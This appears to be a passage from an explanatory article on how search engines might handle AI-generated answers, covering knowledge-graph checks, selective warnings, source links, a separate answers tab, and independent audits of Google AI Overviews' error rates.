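For simple facts, a search engine could check its knowledge graph first and generate an answer only if it finds nothing suitable there. This seems the best default for stable facts such as birthplaces and release dates, because the reader gets one claim instead of a dozen. It works less well for facts that change and for names that several people share. A strict graph-first policy would have failed for Sam Altman's panel, so the engine should also compare the stored fact with recent pages. If they conflict on something serious, such as a death, it should show the sources without choosing an answer.

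For other questions, the engine has to decide when to withhold a generated answer. Blocking whole topics is easy to explain but loses good answers. A ban on health answers, for example, would remove overviews that correctly send people to emergency care. Deciding question by question keeps more of them, but it requires confidence estimates that match actual accuracy.

A search engine can also show an answer with a warning that it may be wrong. In an experiment that Sap described to Ortiz, people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. Nearly 90% trusted replies that opened confidently, while about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when the opening expressed doubt. People may check answers less often in real searches than in an experiment. Still, a warning only on doubtful answers should work better than the same disclaimer under every overview, which gives readers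 no reason to check one answer more than another.

More visible sources would help readers who want to check an answer. Chapekis and colleagues reported that in spring 2025 an overview on a desktop screen highlighted at most three sources, and one on a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* that Google has since published a document on how it selects links for generated answers. Putting a link beside each important claim, in knowledge panels as well as overviews, would make checking quicker. But so few people open sources that better links can't make up for a high error rate.

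Sap suggests moving generated answers to a separate tab, which he thinks would be "slightly" better. Readers could then choose whether to see them, but people who benefit from these answers without looking for them would miss them. A separate tab makes most sense for questions that need a high standard of accuracy, such as those about medication.

Published error rates would make all of these choices easier to judge. Xu and colleagues want Google to explain when overviews appear, set public performance targets for each category and support independent audits. Bader thinks companies that deploy AI on this scale should pay for such audits. The audits would be manageable. If about 9% of answers are wrong, estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,100 randomly chosen answers, or about 60,000 to do so for each of the 19 topic categories in the Xu audit. An outside body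 should draw the sample from real searches so that the company cannot choose easy questions.

Google's recent changes have done little to help with this. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that website owners have been able to see how many clicks they get from both features since December 2026. Those figures don't measure accuracy. In November, Google also stopped showing the name of the Gemini model at the top of AI Mode, so a reader who finds an error rate for a particular model can no longer easily tell whether it applies to the answer on the screen.
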